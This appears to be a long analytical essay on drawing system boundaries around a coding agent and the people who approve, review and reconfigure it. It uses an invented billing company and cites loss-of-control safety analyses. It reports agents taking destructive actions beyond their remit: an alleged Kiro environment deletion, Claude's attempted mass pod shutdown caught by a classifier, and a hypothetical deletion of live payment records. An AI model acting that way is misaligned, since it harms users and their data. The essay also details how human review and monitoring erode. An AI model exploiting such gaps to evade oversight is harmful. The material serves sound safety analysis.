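Feedback raters influence a model only when its developer trains on their judgements. A reviewing engineer can change a system within minutes by approving a new model version, wider permissions for the agent or a different rule about which commands need a prompt. The same engineer often also checks the code the agent writes. An analyst should classify these two jobs separately, because checking code fits the four tests fairly well and changing the system does not.

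### Checking the agent's work and changing the agent

The billing company's engineer reviewed the agent's code on Wednesday, a job that resembled the approving operator's. The engineer saw a proposal, could refuse it, and could have handed part of the checking to an AI code reviewer. The main difference was that the rounding command had already altered the invoices table when the engineer opened the code, so the review could keep faulty code from reaching customers but could not protect the table. The engineer is therefore part of the system when we analyze the released code, but not when we explain why Tuesday's command ran.

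Suppose that on Friday the same engineer approves a new rule that sends every command affecting invoices to the tax team. The tax team now takes part in decisions it never saw before. If the engineer had instead let database commands run without a prompt, the operator would no longer take part in decisions about those commands. Either way, the engineer has changed who belongs to the system, so an analyst who asks whether the engineer is part of it has to specify which version of the system they mean.

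"The system" can mean one configuration, such as a particular model with its instructions, permissions and approval rules. In that sense, Friday's decision replaced one system with another, and the engineer worked on both from outside, much like an enabling system in the ISO standard. "The system" can also mean the billing agent that the company has run since spring, through several models and a dozen rule changes. In that sense, the engineer is part of the system, because nobody could explain how the agent's configuration changed without mentioning the person who approved the changes.

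Companies use the phrase in both senses. A test report describes one configuration, while the claim "our agent has run safely for a year" covers every configuration used that year, so it depends on the people who chose them. An analyst can keep the two senses separate by attaching a change log to the description of the system's boundary, with the date of each change, who approved it and which roles it added or removed.

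### Three safety methods applied to one coding agent

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI developer whose own staff use a coding agent. Engineers there both check work and change the system. The developer is a generic one that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed from public sources, including documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and they do not claim that any company works exactly this way. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

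Carlucci and colleagues place the system boundary at the edge of the organisation. The agent, the engineers who direct it, the reviewers, the monitoring staff and the managers who set policy are inside. Society is outside and has more to lose. If someone steals a model, for example, the developer loses intellectual property, but society may have to live with an uncontrolled copy. Carlucci and colleagues analyse these losses separately because combining them would make the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. Their boundary includes a reviewing engineer both when checking work and when changing the system, but it would probably exclude raters who work for an outside contractor.

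The first method Carlucci and colleagues use, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), checks a design before anyone builds it. It starts from a "concept of operations", a document that sets out who will control what and how they will learn the results. AI developers do not publish one, so the team wrote its own from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. They identified 15 controllers, six of them human roles, and 21 control relationships. Where the sources did not name a controller or a feedback channel, they recorded it as absent rather than guessing. They then compared the resulting requirements with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblower accounts, and marked each one as evidenced, violated or unknown.

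This produced about 50 findings about completeness and consistency. The public documents describe monitoring and code review in some detail, but are much vaguer about who sets policy. Four control actions have no named controller:

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California law requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the model when confidence in it falls
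- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, normally within 15 days

A company may have assigned these jobs without saying so publicly, so Carlucci and colleagues do not conclude that nobody does them. But an outsider cannot check whether the person responsible has the necessary information or authority.

The documents also describe tools that enforce limits on the agent, such as sandboxes (restricted environments in which it runs), but not the engineers who write and revise those limits. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so a reviewer could reasonably approve each of a hundred small exceptions without anyone being responsible for assessing their combined effect.

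Carlucci and colleagues also report that a named officer may expand a model's use before a full audit, while nobody has a matching power to reduce it. This seems too broad, because in their own list of control relationships the same officer can restrict deployment when making scaling decisions. The actual gap is narrower but still important, because the documents do not specify who may pause a model that people are already using.

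The second method is STPA, the control-loop analysis that Rismani and colleagues tried on three other AI systems. Here the controllers are a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. One unsafe control action is stopping the agent too late. The safety team could do this if the person who sees the problem has to wait for permission, or if the warning is stuck in a queue.

Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to help generate about 250 such scenarios, then grouped them into roughly 30 types. Several apply to reviewers, who may stop checking closely after a long run of good results, assume that someone else is checking, or see accurate information without the expertise to recognise a problem. In each case, the reviewer would still have the right job title and full authority to refuse.

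Analysts use the third method, Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to look for harm that arises when everyone works more or less normally. They divide the work into functions and describe what starts each one, what it produces, what must be true before it begins, what it uses, what regulates it and how much time it has. One function's output may start or regulate another, so small variations can combine. For instance, a developer writes a slightly vague request, the agent makes a plausible guess, and a reviewer with a long queue accepts it.

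Carlucci and colleagues modelled six functions. Only code integration, which includes human review, combines four separate influences in a single decision to accept or reject. The reviewer has the developer's submission, the agent's code and explanation, and the company's review rules, and may also have a risk score from the monitoring system. But monitoring takes place after the agent's session ends, so the score may arrive after the code is already in use.

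Carlucci and colleagues' treatment of the people who set policies and permissions also helps classify Friday's decision. In their model of a single coding task, policy-setting is a stable background condition that marks the edge of the analysis. To study gradual change over months, they treat it as an activity that varies like any other. The billing engineer's rule-making can likewise be a fixed condition in an analysis of one repair and part of the system in an analysis of the year.

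### How review weakens without anyone deciding to weaken it

The FRAM analysis suggests four ways a well-designed arrangement could deteriorate. The slowest is drift. For example, a company might grant an exception for an urgent repair and never withdraw it, remove a monitoring rule that has not found a real problem, and leave its review requirements unchanged as the agent produces more code. Each decision may be sensible on its own, but they all respond to the same pressures and all reduce safety.

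Suppose, for illustration, that automatic tests, human review and monitoring each miss 10 percent of harmful changes, and that their mistakes are independent. Only 0.1 percent of harmful changes will get past all three. If drift raises each miss rate to 30 percent, 2.7 percent will get through, which is 27 times as many, although each check misses only three times as many as before. Even more would get through if the checks tended to miss the same changes, which is a real possibility when one language model reviews another's code.

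A new model can cause the same problem suddenly, because reviewers and monitoring staff have learned to look for the old model's mistakes. The effect of the agent's own code on later reviews is harder to notice. The agent reads existing code, including its own earlier work, before it writes more. Over months, the tests and documentation that reviewers use to judge what is normal increasingly reflect the agent's habits. If the billing agent often rounds amounts and also writes the tests, a later reviewer may find that rounding passes every test.

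The agent's explanations can also make human review less independent. A reviewer usually reads the agent's explanation of a change before or alongside the code, and may then look for signs that the code does what the explanation says without asking whether it should. Carlucci and colleagues stress that this can affect even careful reviewers with plenty of time. The billing company could test for this by hiding the explanation from half of its reviewers until they have written down what the code does, then comparing how many planted faults each half finds.

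These patterns are hypotheses. FRAM is meant for work that analysts have observed, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents describing how the work should go. They did not confirm that any of the patterns occurs at a real company. FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that tries to evade its reviewers.

They also warn that other analysts using the same sources could plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. Their own three models illustrate this. The STECA model has separate roles for the person who approves commands and the person who reviews code. The STPA model has one software engineer, who can instruct the agent, stop it and change its permissions, but its list of control actions does not include approving finished code. Someone who saw only the STPA model might conclude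 that code review was not a control. They think the methods make such judgements open to inspection but do not remove them, so a company should ask a second analyst to draw the structure separately before relying on the first.

### Who writes the code and who steers the work

Reports from two AI developers seem to differ on how much engineers still do. In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus (its *S-1*) for a planned share sale. According to Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), Anthropic states in the prospectus that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of code contributions in September, and that engineers increasingly direct and review the work. The same month, Google DeepMind reported that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building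 Itself Yet* (2026).

Anthropic's figure concerns who wrote the code, while Google's concerns whether a person was involved in the change, so they don't show that Anthropic has automated 90 percent of its programming and Google only 12 percent. Both figures could be true of the same 100 changes. Suppose an agent writes the code for 92 of them, a person redirects it during 80 of those, and people write the other eight themselves. AI has then written 92 percent of the changes, and people have steered or contributed to 88 percent.

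The units may differ too. Montoro notes that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes. Montoro also notes that it does not specify how much of Claude's code is used without human corrections. An earlier Anthropic figure was clearer. iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company added to its production codebase in May.

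A broader measure of Anthropic's research is a better comparison with Google's figure. iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude took part in more than 90 percent of the company's research and development, but reached a high level of autonomy on only 26 percent of tasks. Anthropic's September post on the pace of AI development described Claude as leading that work under human supervision. ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026), a news-agency story, instead describes it as work that Claude does by itself. The story leaves out the supervisors, who would be part of the system in any analysis of how the research gets done.

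None of these percentages measures review. One engineer may steer an agent for an hour and release the code without reading it, while another may closely read a change that the agent made on its own. To find out what reviewing engineers contribute, a company has to count the changes that someone read and record what happened as a result.

### How many changes can one engineer read?

Suppose an engineer at the billing company has *T* minutes a day for review, the agent produces *n* changes, and a close reading takes *m* minutes. The share the engineer can read closely is

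share = T / (n × m), up to a maximum of 100 percent

With two hours a day and 15 minutes per change, the engineer can read eight changes a day. These times are assumptions, but the last row of the table applies a reported increase in volume to the billing company. Montoro reports that the average amount of code each Anthropic engineer contributed per day in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

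| Changes per day | Time needed to read them all closely | Share read closely in two hours | Time per change if the engineer opens them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 hours | 100% | 15 minutes |
| 40 | 10 hours | 20% | 3 minutes |
| 360 | 90 hours | 2.2% | 20 seconds |

The calculation assumes that changes stay the same size. If the agent made fewer but larger changes, each would take longer to read, so the total reading time might not fall much. Reading everything in the last row would take twelve people working eight-hour days.

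The engineer reads only eight of the 360 changes, so how the company chooses them strongly affects how many harmful ones it catches. Suppose the engineer catches 80 percent of the harmful changes they read closely. If they pick the eight at random, the company will catch about 1.8 percent of all harmful changes. If an automatic check puts half of the harmful changes among the eight, the company will catch 40 percent. The engineer spends the same two hours in both cases, so most of the improvement comes from whoever designed the check.

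AI developers already ration human attention this way when they monitor their agents. Carlucci and colleagues cite an Anthropic risk report that describes automated systems filtering and summarising the agents' activity, with people reviewing roughly thirty summaries a week. An analyst who studies only those reviewers will miss the people who decide what the filter passes on.

### When a reviewer becomes a formality

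A reviewer is a formality if the same changes would take effect, in the same form and at about the same time, without the review. A high approval rate does not prove that a reviewer is a formality, because a reviewing engineer, unlike an operator who can only approve or reject, can ask for corrections and then approve the improved version. An engineer who eventually approves everything may have changed half of it. Developers may also prepare submissions more carefully because they expect someone to read them.

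The time spent on a review is better evidence, but it can reveal only the worst cases. Nobody can closely read a long change in 20 seconds, but an engineer who knows the billing software may need only a glance to notice that a change affects tax and stop to read it. That engineer's review could be essential for ten changes a day even if it is a formality for the other 350.

The company could measure this by randomly sending some low-risk changes through without human review, then asking a second engineer to read a sample of both groups closely. If the reviewed changes contain as many faults as the unreviewed ones, the review is probably adding little. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers track the quality of sampled reviews and the volume of agent-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity. They suggest publishing only summary figures and giving the details to an auditor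 in confidence, since the full data could reveal security weaknesses.

Engineers whose code review has become a formality may still have great influence over the system. The billing company might make only ten changes a month to its agent's permissions, model or approval rules, few enough for an engineer to study each one. As the volume of code grows, these changes increasingly determine what the agent can do, so an analyst should examine them before concluding that people no longer matter.

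AI is also starting to do some of this work. Montoro reports that Claude helps Anthropic process training data, run safety audits and review code for its successors. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research in October, and concluded that people remained involved as some parts became automated. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that by late November the company was crediting recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) for Gemini's progress, and that AI agents controlled part of the computing resources used to develop later versions. An agent that helps choose or test its successor does some of the reviewing engineer's second job, so the analyst should record who could have rejected its recommendation.

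### When the vendor can still change the model

The billing company's engineers can change its agent, and the vendor may also be able to update the model, its standard instructions or its safety checks. A US court recently considered whether a vendor's continuing influence can be a security risk to a customer.

The customer was the Pentagon, which had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted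 the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

This reasoning is close to the control criterion, because it concerns what the vendor can do. Under the information-flow criterion, a vendor that could have changed the model on Tuesday but didn't would not help explain what happened that day. A customer planning for next year still has good reason to care about that power, especially if the vendor and the customer disagree about how to use the product.

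The ruling does not make Anthropic's engineers part of the Pentagon's system, since a supplier can threaten a system from outside. The wider dispute is not over. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

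The billing company needs to know which changes the vendor can make without its approval. If the company can keep a fixed model version and test each update before adopting it, its own engineer decides when the model changes. If updates arrive automatically, the vendor's engineers decide, and the company should include them in its control diagram even though it cannot give them instructions. It should also record each vendor update in its change log.

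## What to do when the tests disagree

An operator who approves every prompt out of habit can pass one of the four tests and fail another. The table below compares the roles at the billing company, with separate rows for the reviewing engineer's two jobs.

| Role | Substitution | Information flow | Control | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving operator | Inside when filtering commands, unclear when granting permission | Inside if the operator knows something the machine doesn't, close to outside if the operator approves from habit | Outside the agent, inside the company's safety loop | Has a name in the log and may take the blame, but the company is liable |
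| Feedback rater | Same status as an AI judge: inside training, outside a single session | Outside while the weights are fixed, inside across retraining | Outside, because the developer decides how to use the ratings | Outside, because the developer answers for the model |
| Reviewing engineer who checks code | Inside for released code, as an AI reviewer would be | Inside for changes the engineer really reads | Inside, with power to refuse or correct a change | Answers for approving the release |
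| Reviewing engineer who changes rules | Poor fit, because the change can alter who belongs to the system | Outside for one repair, inside over several months | Inside, one level above the operator | Answers for the change, if the company records who made it |

### Where the answers conflict

The operator who approves out of habit is the hardest case. A classifier doing the same job would count as part of the system, so the operator passes the substitution test. The operator's clicks carry almost no information, since anyone could predict them. The operator has formal control because the refuse button works, and is easy to blame because the log records the account name.

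These results are compatible. The job is part of the system, but the person assigned to it is hardly doing it. An analyst who reported only "inside" or "outside" would omit the most useful finding, that the person with the least influence over the outcome may be held responsible for it.

The engineer who changes rules adds no information on the day of an incident but has real power over what happens. Feedback raters have influence but no control or accountability.

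When the tests disagree, an analyst can draw a separate boundary for each question, give one test priority, treat membership as a matter of degree, or change the job.

### One boundary for each question

If each question gets its own boundary, the operator can be inside the system when the company investigates a damaged table and outside it when the company tests how the agent behaves without prompts. Hutchins (2013) supports this flexibility in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*. He describes distributed cognition as a way of looking at the world, and says that its unit of analysis depends on the scale of the study and can shift during an activity. Once the analyst has chosen a question and a scale, however, Hutchins treats the boundaries as an empirical matter that depends on how densely information flows across the system.

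Blomberg draws a mainly negative lesson from the debate over where thinking ends. The skin and skull are not automatically the edge of a cognitive process, but it does not follow that anyone has found the true edge somewhere else. Blomberg also separates the unit of analysis, meaning whatever a researcher has to study, from the boundary of cognition. In a London Underground control room, for example, two members of staff constantly watched each other's work and made their own actions visible to each other. A researcher has to study both people to understand either, but need not claim that the control room thinks.

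Others want a boundary that does not depend on what the analyst is asking. Hutchins suggested drawing it where interaction drops sharply, which would leave out an operator who only clicks yes or no. Andy Clark rejects that criterion and asks instead whether a person's inner processes have adapted, through learning and practice, to rely on something outside. An operator who has stopped looking for certain mistakes because the software always catches them might well meet Clark's criterion. The two criteria can therefore conflict, since one can include an operator whom the other excludes. It is reasonable to want a non-arbitrary boundary, but so far there is no agreement on which criterion should set it.

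The more serious practical problem with using several boundaries is that a company can include people when it claims safety and exclude them when it claims autonomy. In the invented trial of 1,000 sessions, the operator refused 19 of the agent's 20 destructive commands. Suppose the agent also asked for approval an average of 12 times per session. If the company advertises "one harmful incident in 1,000 sessions, with no human help", it is basing the safety figure on the agent and operator together, but the autonomy claim on the software alone. If it includes the operator in the safety figure, it also has to report about 12,000 human decisions.

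The company can guard against this by stating the boundary beside each claim and using the same boundary for all claims that appear together. It could still choose a flattering question, but readers could see that it had.

### Priority for one test

A company could also prevent such switching by choosing one test and always following it. This works when a law or contract has already fixed the purpose. European data-protection law, for example, gives a person's actual influence on a decision more weight than their job title.

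Always giving the same test priority is risky because every test misses something. If information flow has priority, the company may remove an operator whose single refusal each year saves the database. If control has priority, an operator who never reads the prompts still counts as a safeguard. If accountability has priority, the analysis excludes the agent and includes the finance director. The substitution test cannot settle anything until someone has justified including the machine. Whoever chooses the test can usually predict who will count as part of the system, so the argument over the boundary would become an argument over which test to use.

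Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, likewise argues that anyone who concentrated on trust and transparency would overlook other factors in how closely people and their tools work together, such as how information travels and how a tool changes its user's abilities. Heersmink was replying to Robert Clowes, who had suggested that trust and transparency were the most important factors.

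### Degrees of membership

Heersmink instead describes how closely a person and a tool are integrated, using eight dimensions that are all matters of degree. On this view, a notebook that someone uses constantly is more closely integrated with their thinking than a metro map they use for a few days in a strange city. He developed the dimensions for people using tools such as notebooks and maps, but expects them to work equally well for several agents working together. Osler's *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) applies the same approach to chatbots.

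The last column below applies the dimensions to two invented operators. One reads each prompt and sometimes asks for changes, and the other has approved prompts out of habit for a year.

| Dimension | What it measures | Which operator scores higher? |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow | How much information passes, in which directions, and whether each step builds on the last | Careful |
| Reliability | Whether each can reach the other when needed | Equal |
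| Durability | Whether they work together once, repeatedly or permanently | Equal |
| Trust | How far the person accepts the information as true | Habitual |
| Procedural transparency | How little conscious attention the person needs to use the tool | Habitual |
| Informational transparency | How easily the person understands the content | Careful |
| Individualisation | How far the person and the tool have adapted to each other | Could be either |
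| Transformation | How far use has changed the person's abilities or the tool | Could be either, since one has learned to spot risks and the other to click quickly |

Habit raises the operator's score for trust and procedural transparency, although it makes the operator a worse check on the agent. Heersmink distinguishes trust that follows conscious evaluation from trust given without thinking, so an analyst could record which kind the operator has. But the dimensions measure how closely people and tools fit together, and a close fit can produce bad results. Osler discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II and received encouraging replies. Osler argues that the chatbot had become part of the process that sustained his delusions.

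The dimensions also don't settle whether someone is part of the system, because Heersmink declines to rank them or set a threshold and accepts that there is a grey area. The company still has to make some yes-or-no decisions, such as whose work an audit should cover, but a profile based on the dimensions is more useful for comparing the same operator in January and June. If trust has risen while the operator's comments and questions have disappeared, the company should find out why.

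### Changing the job

The tests also disagree because of how the company has divided the work. The tax team has the relevant knowledge, the operator presses the button, the engineer can change the rules, and the person named in the log gets the blame. The company could give influence, control and accountability to the same people instead of arguing about the operator's status.

If a command would delete billing records, the approval prompt could go to the person responsible for those records and include the database's name and the number of affected rows. That person would have time to check the command and the authority to refuse it, and would be accountable only for decisions of this kind. A classifier could handle the routine commands. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, which gives some reason to think that people engage more when a decision is large enough to judge.

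Automated filters can also stop some large mistakes before a person has to. Anthropic reports that, during a long session inside the company, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic chose to publish this one example, so it doesn't show how often a filter would succeed, but few people would want to rely on a tired operator to catch such commands.

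Concentrating influence, control and accountability in one person can remove a useful check. An engineer who proposes a change, approves it and answers for it has nobody to catch a mistake, which is why many companies separate these jobs. The company should therefore ensure that whoever is accountable for a decision also has influence and control over it, while giving different decisions to different people. Even this may fail if the agent produces work faster than anyone can understand it. No suitable person then exists, and appointing one anyway would only create a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

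The company also can't use a new job description to explain an incident that happened under the old one. For past events, it still needs to choose a system boundary that suits its question. The disagreement among the tests can then help it decide what to change.

### Who gets to draw the line?

Choosing the question gives an analyst considerable power. In *Critical Systems Heuristics*, Ulrich and Reynolds (2020) point out that every map of a system includes some facts and leaves out others. Once people act on the map, this selection will serve some of them better than others. Their method, boundary critique, uses Ulrich's checklist of 12 questions, which cover benefits, knowledge and legitimacy as well as control. On legitimacy, the analyst asks who represents people who suffer the consequences without taking part, and what opportunity those people have to object.

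In one of their examples, land-use projects in Guyana affected Makushi communities that were not directly involved in them. Customers who receive wrong invoices from the billing company are in a similar position. The operator takes part in the work but may have no more say than the customers in how an investigator draws the boundary.

According to i2Insights, choosing which boundary judgements to act on is a question of legitimacy, not validity. More measurements can show what each boundary leaves out, but not whose losses deserve attention. Ulrich and Reynolds do not conclude that every map is equally good, since people can still compare maps and the consequences of using them. Discussion among the people affected also can't change facts, such as whether the prompt named the database.

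Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion from an old puzzle. If someone removes grains of sand from a heap one at a time, when does it stop being a heap? Some philosophers think there is an exact number of grains that we don't know, some think heaps themselves have no exact boundary, and others think the boundary depends on how a community uses the word. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz argue that developers face similar vagueness about what makes an AI system safe and cannot remove it with mathematics alone. They want the people affected to have ways to reject a specification as well as supply data for it. For the billing company, this could mean letting operators and customer-support staff challenge an incident report before managers approve it.

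A dispute over an Amazon outage shows why the choice can matter. In December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. TechTarget relays a Financial Times report in which an anonymous source said Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon responded that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said any developer tool could have caused the same problem, and introduced mandatory peer review for production access, among other safeguards.

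Both accounts could be true. Excessive access may have allowed the agent to delete the environment, but that does not explain why the agent would choose to delete it. An investigator who follows Amazon's account will tighten permissions and add a reviewing engineer, while one who also considers the agent's choice will ask why it did not attempt a smaller repair. Amazon has the best evidence about what happened, but it makes Kiro, so it has an interest in where the system's boundary is drawn.

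Fortune (2026) reports that a later internal Amazon document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference to AI before a meeting. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. The deletion may have corrected a mistake, but anyone who read only the final version would not know that the boundary had been drawn differently in an earlier draft.

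### The sixtieth prompt

Suppose a developer at the billing company asks the agent to remove test accounts left over from an old trial. During the morning, the operator answers 59 of the agent's prompts, almost all for harmless commands, and refuses one of them. In the sixtieth, the agent asks for permission to run a clean-up script on inactive accounts. The operator approves it after three seconds, and the script deletes the payment records of 4,200 real customers. The company restores the previous night's backup but loses the records of that morning's payments.

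The investigator starts by writing down the question: "Why did the agent delete live payment records, and what should the company change to prevent a repeat?" The trace shows that the script took the database's address from a settings file, which pointed to the live database, not the test copy. The model had not opened that file, and the prompt did not show the address. Two weeks earlier, during an urgent repair, an engineer had given the agent permission to delete live records, and nobody had withdrawn it. A manager had also received complaints about the number of prompts.

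The investigator next applies the four tests to the operator. The operator was filtering commands, and so passes the substitution test. The operator refused one command in 60, so each click carries at most 0.12 bits of information on average. The operator could have refused the command but couldn't see which database it would affect, and so had little real control. The first draft of the incident report nevertheless gives "operator error" as the cause, because the log contains the operator's name.

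The low information score doesn't justify leaving the operator out, because refusing this particular command would have saved the records. But an investigator who looked only at the operator would miss the permission that made the deletion possible. The investigator therefore compares several boundaries.

| Boundary | What the investigator examines | What the company repairs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | Why the agent proposed the script without checking which database it would use | Make the agent confirm the database and count the rows before any deletion |
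| The agent and the operator | What the prompt showed, how fast the operator answered and how many prompts came before | Show the database name and row count, and send fewer prompts |
| Also the engineer, over two weeks | Why the agent could delete live records and why the exception remained | Withdraw the permission and give future exceptions an expiry date |
| Also the managers | Who knew about the overload and who decided how often to make backups | Name someone to act on complaints, and back up payments hourly |
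| Also the model's developer, over several versions | Whether training rewarded finishing a task more than checking it | Report the case to the vendor and test new versions for the same behaviour |

Each wider boundary gives the company another possible repair, but some repairs work better than others. Giving the operator a break would probably help only a little. If a rested operator did as well as Anthropic's testers early in their sessions, the deletion would still go through about five times in six, and perhaps more often, because this command looked less dangerous than those in the experiment. A classifier might also have missed the command unless its input included the database's address. Withdrawing the permission would have protected the records no matter what anyone clicked.

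The investigator settles on a boundary that covers two weeks and includes the agent, the developer, the operator, the engineer and the managers. The model's developer stays outside for now because the company has one incident and no evidence that the agent regularly chooses deletion. A practical rule is to stop widening the boundary when the next layer contains nothing the company could fix or reasonably ask someone else to fix. If the incident recurs after the company has withdrawn the permission and improved the prompt, the investigator should widen the boundary.

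### A boundary statement

The investigator can record these choices in a boundary statement of less than a page. The example below is for the deleted payment records.

| Item | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The question and who will use the answer | Explain the deletion and prevent another, for the engineering managers |
| Time span | The start, the end and any system changes in between | From the day the agent received the permission until the company restored the data, with one model version throughout |
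| People included | Each person's role and what they did | The developer who made the request, the operator who approved the script, the engineer who gave the permission and the managers who set the workload |
| Test used | The test that decided the boundary, and why | Control, because the company wants to know who could have prevented the deletion |
| Evidence | Records, observations and interviews, including gaps | The log, the prompt's text, the permission history and four interviews, but no record of what the operator read |
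| Rival boundary | The best alternative and what would follow from it | The agent and the operator only, which would improve the prompt but leave the permission in place |
| What would change the verdict | A finding that would move someone in or out | Proof that the vendor changed the model that morning, which would bring in the vendor's engineers |

The investigator should specify the purpose and time span before looking for causes. Someone who prefers the rival boundary should describe it, because the investigator may otherwise make it look weaker than it is. In this case, that could be a manager who thinks the operator was careless.

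### Common errors

Most mistakes in drawing a boundary leave signs that a reader can find without repeating the analysis.

| Error | How it shows itself |
|---|---|
| Using different boundaries for claims that appear together | A safety figure includes the operator's refusals, but the autonomy figure beside it leaves out the operator's work |
| Treating a name in the log as proof of control | The report identifies who approved a command but not what that person could see |
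| Treating a high approval rate as proof that a person has no effect | A proposal to remove the operator quotes the rate but doesn't examine the refusals |
| Leaving out the time span | Two analysts disagree about the raters although both have their facts right |
| Stopping at human error | The only repairs are a reminder, a training course or a warning |
| Treating "environment" as "unimportant" | The report puts the vendor outside the system and then ignores its updates |
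| Including only people who appear in the logs | The report lists everyone who clicked something, but nobody who set a rule or a workload |

The last error is easy to miss because a report based on logs can look thorough. In the deletion case, the log would give the exact second of all 60 clicks, but the manager who ignored the complaints would not appear in it. An investigator can check for such gaps by asking the operator which people could have made the job easier, then looking for them in the report.
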